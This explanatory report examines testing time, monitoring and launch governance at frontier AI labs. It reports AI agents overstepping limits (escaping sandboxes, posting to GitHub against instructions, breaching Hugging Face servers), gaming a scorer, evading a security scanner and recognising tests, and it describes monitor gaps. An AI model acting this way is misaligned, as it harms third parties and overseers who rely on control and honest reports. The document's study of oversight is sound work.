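Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of time pressure than an anonymous complaint, because the company had little to gain by volunteering it. Anthropic didn't say how long the evaluations should have taken or whether its staff skipped any. But the disclosure shows that a lab can save testing time in a way no schedule would reveal, since the tests could all run on the planned dates while people understood less of the software behind them.

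### How long outside testers have had

Besides METR, outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue goals of their own. The dates below for METR's work come from the list of reports in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release on August 7, 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that an interim report went to OpenAI on August 1, so testers had closer to three weeks before that report.

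| Date | Tester and model | Time | Access | Testers' caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | METR, GPT-4.5 | One week before release | Earlier checkpoint, some technical information and internal results | Preliminary evaluations only |
| Apr 2025 | METR, o3 and o4-mini, as reported by TechCrunch | "Relatively short" | Tests with simple scaffolds | More effort would probably raise scores |
| Aug 2025 | METR, GPT-5 | Four weeks before release | Full reasoning traces and background information | No assessment of misuse or alignment; OpenAI had to approve the report |
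| Nov 2025 | METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 days from first access to draft report | Early checkpoint, then the final one; reasoning traces | OpenAI's assurances unverified; OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Feb 2026 | UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's system card | Three working days | Early snapshot | Few sabotage scenarios; the model may behave differently in real use |
| Feb 2026 | Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's system card | Checkpoints received January 24 and 26 | Two checkpoints, the first an early one | No formal assessment; no evidence for or against alignment |
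| Jun 2026 | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | No robust measurement; OpenAI had to approve the report |

METR had one week to test GPT-4.5 and four weeks to test GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after the Financial Times report, so its testing time did not shrink steadily. Its access also improved over that period. Testers who can read a model's reasoning may find in a day what a longer series of tests might miss, so the number of days is only a rough guide to how much they could learn.

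The table doesn't include planned durations, so it can't show whether anyone compressed these tests. Three days may have been enough for the limited set of scenarios that UK AISI ran. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for both its main test snapshot and the final model. A follow-up like this takes little effort and helps show whether early results apply to the released model, although the published summary doesn't explain how UK AISI did it.

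Apollo Research saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. A model may behave better than usual in what appears to be a test, so Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial new experiments. These would have taken significant time to develop, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. On February 6, Anthropic published the first correction to the finished system card, 13 days after Apollo received its first checkpoint.

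UK AISI, by contrast, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3 percent of interactions, against about 11 percent for the two earlier Claude models it tested. The two organisations may have used very different scenarios, or versions of the model that behaved differently. UK AISI also found that when Opus 4.6 was asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it answered correctly 80 percent of the time. If the model doesn't mention being in a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

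### Why testers are falling behind

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios didn't name these testers or say how many cases there were, so the report is better evidence that short testing periods occur than of how common they are.

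Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other organisations and quickly reach limits on its use. These limits can matter as much as the number of days testers are given. METR's suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 170 tasks, and METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. One attempt at each task could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 10,000 tokens per second, that would take a little over six days. If three testers shared the limit equally, each would need almost 19 days.

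Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million tokens, and stopping there would cut the time for a single tester to about one day. METR had to allow the larger budget to find this out.

New tests also cost more as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client asked for a harder hacking test in which models find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. More time before a release wouldn't remove that cost.

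Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers get little time and limited access because labs let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but labs provide the access and computing credit it needs. In its reports on OpenAI's models, METR warned that the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed METR's conclusions.

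Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argued that outside testing should take place during training because harm can begin before release. METR similarly suggested in its GPT-5 report that developers should ideally assess further development before or during training. Earlier testing would give testers more time, but the versions they examined would be less like the one the public receives.

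### Rules on minimum testing time

The EU has come closest to a standard for how long such tests should last. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained, but it helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to a copy of the European Commission's list on AI for Less Suffering. Companies may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

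According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The Code sets no fixed minimum, but gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. A lab that allows less may still comply if it can explain why its case justifies an unusually short period.

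The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate time, access, information and other resources. These include access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and enough computing power to repeat tests. METR's experience with the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why test plans should allow for repeats.

The Code exempts labs from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when a lab's model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The second is when a lab searches early and can't find qualified evaluators, though it must then account for the added uncertainty. The Code suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days, but this doesn't determine how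 long they get to test.

METR's 10 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included only nine weekdays, and UK AISI spent three working days on Opus 4.6. Both periods are much shorter than the Code's example. That doesn't prove a breach, because the example also includes time to design a test, and both testers may have prepared most of their tests beforehand. The labs' own staff may also have spent much longer on the same risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, still used the Code's terms as a reference point for outside testing at eight developers, including Google DeepMind.

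The Code's example also leaves room for testing to overlap with development, because the passage on testing time doesn't require evaluators to spend the 20 days with the release candidate. A lab could arguably give them 17 days with checkpoints and three with the candidate.

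## Using and testing models internally before review is finished

A lab that gives testers all the time they need before launch can still review a model too late, because it uses the model internally long before the public can. METR described this problem in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. METR accepted that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. A car maker, for example, can leave crash tests until late in development because a car won't hurt anyone before people drive it.

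A capable AI model can do harm while it is still inside the lab. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. An employee could misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The risk of theft is harder to reverse than the risk of misuse, because a lab can stop its staff from using a model, but someone might steal the weights for as long as the lab keeps them.

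METR still considered pre-release tests necessary, but it also wanted labs to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before staff used a model widely. It also called for forecasts of what future models could do, stronger security, and closer monitoring inside the lab. METR gave no example of an unreleased model that had harmed outsiders. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

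### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI first encountered a milder form of the problem with a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. In about May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, disclosed that the model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

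This model often kept trying to get past the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where earlier models usually gave up. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour of trying, the model got past its restrictions and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post but couldn't take back the method, which was harmless, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the post.

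In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing, and its written reasoning included the aim of avoiding the scanner. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time, so they can miss this kind of behaviour when each step looks acceptable on its own.

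OpenAI suspended access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examined the whole sequence of actions and could pause the work until the user had checked it.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before running and did no damage, but a stricter reviewer might have rated it higher. OpenAI published no counts and noted that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

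OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so labs should combine testing with limited, monitored use.

Some OpenAI staff used the model before its review was complete and found faults that the tests had missed, while the company could still retrain it. This is a reasonable argument for early internal use, provided someone is watching the model and can stop it. On the day OpenAI published its account of this, its investigators linked the company's own agents to an attack that nobody at OpenAI had noticed while it was happening.

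### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models to find out what they could do and which safeguards they would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in these tests, which were copies of the models working on tasks with software tools, ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products. The agents found unauthorised ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

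Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most had already found a way to produce the answers to their test without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

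The test encouraged this persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the attack, as the accounts from OpenAI, Axios and Forlini show:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
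|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity shut down a shared internal service | Security staff fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
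| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluation and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents |

The agents had set up a new message board by July 8, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the peak. In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to part of its research systems.

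The most important scheduling decision was to restart the evaluation in July. Security staff had repaired the service, but OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't yet understand what the agents' communication meant for safety. Restarting before anyone had finished working out what had gone wrong was a risky form of overlap, because the missing findings concerned whether the next run would be safe. The people who restarted the tests also lacked information that colleagues had gathered in May. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a more centralised process for responding to incidents.

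OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to detect this type of behaviour during the investigation. An alert also doesn't stop an evaluation unless staff act on it, and on June 27 they had decided not to.

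In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testers may still need to leave such protections off, as they do with helpful-only models. But they can still monitor an agent closely, because monitoring doesn't make it less capable.

The incident supports METR's claim that models can be dangerous before release, but it also complicates the advice to test earlier. The harm came from a test of dangerous capabilities, so running such tests earlier without securing the systems that run them also creates the danger earlier.

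### What employees had warned about

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, September 29, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

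The Times had seen messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response came from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the matter. In the longer version published by DT Next, two employees said staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly each time.

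Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some development. In the response the Times quoted, he didn't address whether executives had put the release date first. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

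### Would more time have prevented the incident?

The employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later named the lack of it as one reason the agents had got so far. The executives' reported answer suggests that the release schedule was one reason this weakness remained. But the public record doesn't show that a later launch would have prevented the attack.

The Times didn't name the models or tests that the employees had written about. The research model behind most of the attack wasn't meant for release, so it had no launch date. Pressure to launch other models could still have affected it, for example if OpenAI had delayed monitoring on test systems that the models shared, but no published account shows that this happened.

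The benefit of any extra time would also have depended on how OpenAI used it. Running the same unmonitored evaluation for longer would have given the agents more time to attack. Extending the monitors to cover the evaluation might have helped, and OpenAI's later response suggests roughly how long that would have taken. On August 18, about four weeks after discovering its role, the company announced that it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

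If OpenAI had started the same work when its staff saw the first signs in late May, and had worked at the same speed, the monitors would have been ready in late June, about two weeks before the attack. This estimate is optimistic, because OpenAI did the actual work after the attack, when it moved staff from other work and kept many projects paused until they met the new rules. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the models being monitored.

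Better monitoring would not have removed the other causes. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox beforehand. Axios reported that during one training run, OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken or missing tools in ways it hadn't intended. A slower schedule would have prevented that only if someone had used the time to check which behavior was being rewarded.

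Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training. He told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other labs weren't much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so OpenAI's release schedule can't fully explain such failures.

No public investigation has examined the schedule. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, but it covered how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13, not how managers planned the tests. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

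METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, in which independent researchers could run the models, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To judge the role of time pressure, investigators would also need to know when the employees sent their emails, what the launch plans were at the time, and why staff continued the evaluation in June and restarted it in July. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

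On the current evidence, monitoring these tests would probably have given OpenAI a chance to stop the attack. It is less certain that the company would have taken that chance, given what happened on June 27.

### The pauses that followed

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each project separately before letting it resume. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

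OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test whether the new safeguards worked. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

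Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, although the company had already suspended staff access to the long-running model. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own announcement, however, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent.

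Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on August 31. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents, which it had made public in July. In one, an outside organisation set up the test environment incorrectly and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

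Anthropic paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending staff review or better monitoring tools.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security conditions before it could return to its old job, so its product development waited for the safety work instead of running in parallel with it.

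### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new safeguards failed within weeks. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web during a training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, if staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to pause the activity behind it. The published accounts don't establish whether this alert was one of the most serious.

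After stopping that run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the pause would end only after OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the gap and did more red teaming. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. KQED's headline linked the pause to earlier activity on government websites, but OpenAI attributed it to the September 20 escape. Soon afterwards, OpenAI also dropped plans to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

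OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted the 11 days from September 20, when staff stopped the first run. It announced the restart only on October 23, so for three weeks outsiders couldn't tell from its statements that training had resumed.

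During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

These results are some of the best evidence that setting aside time for security work can make testing safer, since the search found serious weaknesses in less than two weeks. But OpenAI had also spent two weeks in the summer strengthening the same kinds of systems and missed the gap that the agent used in September. Completing a pause of a fixed length is therefore weak evidence that the work is finished. OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause were a better test, although the company itself decided when it had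 met them.

On October 22, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

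## Who can delay a launch, and what happens to late warnings

The labs have written rules about who decides whether to delay a single launch, which is a smaller decision than the pauses of 2026 that stopped work on many models at once. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff produce the evidence and can recommend a delay, but top executives make the final decision unless the board steps in.

### Sign-off at OpenAI

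OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds. Staff decide in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They then run automated tests and put the results in the Capabilities Report. After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

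For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write the Safeguards Report. It describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can accept the remaining risk and launch. They can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

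Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A chair who opposes a launch may therefore need to be reappointed by the people who want it to go ahead. If the board made these appointments, the advice would be more independent, though the chief executive could still reject it.

OpenAI can ask the group for an urgent review when a warning arrives suddenly. The framework sets no minimum time for any review and doesn't explicitly require a launch to wait for an urgent one. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A tester can use this to check whether a finding reached the group.

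In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run evaluations and decide when a model needs more safeguards. That work informs release decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but leadership still makes the final decision.

These rules come from the framework's April 2025 version, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it was still rewriting it when it found that Astra might have done so, so it had to work out the standard while preparing a model that would have to meet it. People in that position know which standard the model could pass, which is a good reason to finish the rules first.

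OpenAI later decided to release Astra but at first limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. A release gate can therefore lead to a restricted launch, which lets a lab act on a warning without delaying the launch.

### Sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the versions in force in 2025, staff wrote up the evidence on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decided whether it had. OpenAI has noted that its two reports parallel Anthropic's.

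The same two executives propose changes to the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. The trust's main power is to appoint directors. TIME had reported that the trust would choose three of the five directors by November 2024, but six months after that date Anthropic's website listed only four.

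Perrigo pointed out in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic itself judges whether it has followed the policy, and that breaking it carries no outside penalty except possible damage to its reputation. The EU's rules have since added some outside pressure, but they leave the launch decision to the company.

Google DeepMind has published less about individual decisions. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a general release requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model has reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three labs' early policies. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment and expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

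### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases are one way to do this. Safety cases can inform decisions about internal use and public release.

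A test report can list results without explaining why they show that something is safe, but a safety case has to make that argument. Before July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have truthfully reported that it had tested its sandbox. To argue that its hacking evaluations were safe to run, it would also have had to explain what would happen if an agent escaped, and it would have found that those evaluations had no monitor.

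Under the process OpenAI described in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model, which has no live internet access. After the first review, staff can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. This raises the risks, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring, IT之家 reported. Before external deployment, OpenAI must also guard against misuse by large numbers of strangers.

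If a lab reviews internal and public use separately, a late warning about public use needn't stop internal use, and product engineers can keep building while safety staff finish the final review. Each review still needs evidence about the stage it covers. For example, good behaviour in a sealed sandbox is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can read employees' messages.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation during training. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and unpredictable behaviour.

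Under OpenAI's guidelines, labs should check training data by hand as well as with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work. The guidelines also include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a monitor that alerts staff and automatically pauses a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

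One of the guidelines depends on safety testing overlapping with development. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from a frontier training run to attack the sandboxes and research systems around it, after analyzing whether the attack itself is safe. These unfinished models help test the barriers that later versions will face.

By November OpenAI had built part of this process into its software. A system called Control Room gives each research job an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks that number before producing any output. Staff must link every research job that uses agents to an approved safety case. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room cuts off the job's output within 35 seconds, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room itself fails, every request for output fails too.

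A team in a hurry can argue with a committee, but it would have to bypass the software to run a job that Control Room had stopped. The system is still only as strict as whoever approves the safety cases, and Raj doesn't identify them in the article.

OpenAI has also invited Apollo Research to check its claims by placing a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The published terms let the assessors examine and criticise the company's safety cases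 but do not give them a veto over a launch.

### Why a late warning needs stronger evidence

Suppose that a tester suspects a serious fault and thinks there is a probability *q* that it is real. Launching with the fault would cost the lab an amount *H*, and a delay long enough to find and fix it would cost *D*. On average, the delay is worth it if:

*q* × *H* > *D*, or *q* > *D*/*H*

In an invented example, *H* is $50 million. Early in the schedule, before anyone has promised a date, a delay might cost $2 million, so the lab should investigate any fault with more than a 4 percent chance of being real. A week before launch, the company may have told customers the date, booked advertising and connected the finished product to the model. If a delay now costs $10 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If a tester puts the chance at 10 percent, the same evidence would justify a delay early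 in the schedule but not a week before launch.

Parallel product work raises *D* because engineers may have to rework what they have built and rearrange later projects. Money already spent on the product shouldn't count, because the lab can't get it back by launching. Managers may count it anyway, particularly if they approved the spending.

A late objection therefore needs stronger evidence when testers have the least time to gather it. Testers who see a sign of trouble early might spend two weeks investigating it, but those who see the same sign three days before launch have only an impression and a few examples to present. *H* also counts only the lab's own losses, so it again leaves out harm to strangers.

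A lab can reduce the problem by choosing its conditions before it knows the results or the size of the delay. OpenAI does this for dangerous capabilities by setting scores in advance. The lab also needs a rule for unclear results. An unclear result allows the launch if the lab's default is to launch unless testers show that the model is dangerous, but stops it if testers must first show that the model is safe.

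Labs can also keep *D* low by preparing stronger safeguards during testing. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. If testers then confirm the danger a week before launch, the lab may be able to turn on safeguards it has already built.

### Clauses about competitors

A lab also loses more by delaying if a rival can launch in the meantime, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written this concern into their policies.

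OpenAI's framework brings in competitors at two points. In judging whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A separate clause covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only under these conditions:

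- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once the same capability is available in another model. A criminal whom ChatGPT refuses could use the other model. This argument is reasonable if the two models are equally capable and equally easy to get, but weaker if OpenAI's model is better, cheaper or already on the criminal's phone.

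The condition about remaining more protective than the other lab sets a low minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three labs each block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and one of them cuts this to 80 percent. If the other two had clauses like OpenAI's, they could each go down to 81 percent and still be more protective than the first. The requirement not to increase the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had increased.

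In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

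That reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one lab doesn't stop the others, but the exemption may cover most of the situations in which a pause would matter. A lab that is behind has no lead, and the lab in front may have only a small one. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and if the typical seven weeks in first place doesn't qualify, it would rarely have to pause.

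Critics had objected to Anthropic's earlier changes on similar grounds. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, eight days after updating its policy. Obsolete found that the updated policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the company had a defined process for making changes. Obsolete accepted that a lab should revise its policy as it learns more, but asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

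The article also quotes an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI approached human level, when competitive pressure would take over. Version 3.0 fits that prediction, although Anthropic has continued to delay some of its work. The Greek technology site InfoCom, relying on TechCrunch's reporting, said Anthropic postponed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and described the decision as independent of any safety incident.

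OpenAI, which did slow down, has complained about the same pressure. It paused some of its training in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

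OpenAI proposed a shared standard that would require every lab to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. A cautious lab would then lose less by waiting. InfoCom reported that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between labs. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

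### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet close to release, a test result suggested the model could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic delayed the release for ten days before deciding it could go ahead. Under the company's policy, the decision belonged to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan.

Ten days is probably too short to recruit people for a new uplift trial, but it is long enough to reread existing answers, consult specialists and repeat automated tests. Anthropic accepted the delay because a result was uncertain. The delay gave the decision better support, and Anthropic then released the model under ASL-2, the same level of safeguards it had used for earlier models.

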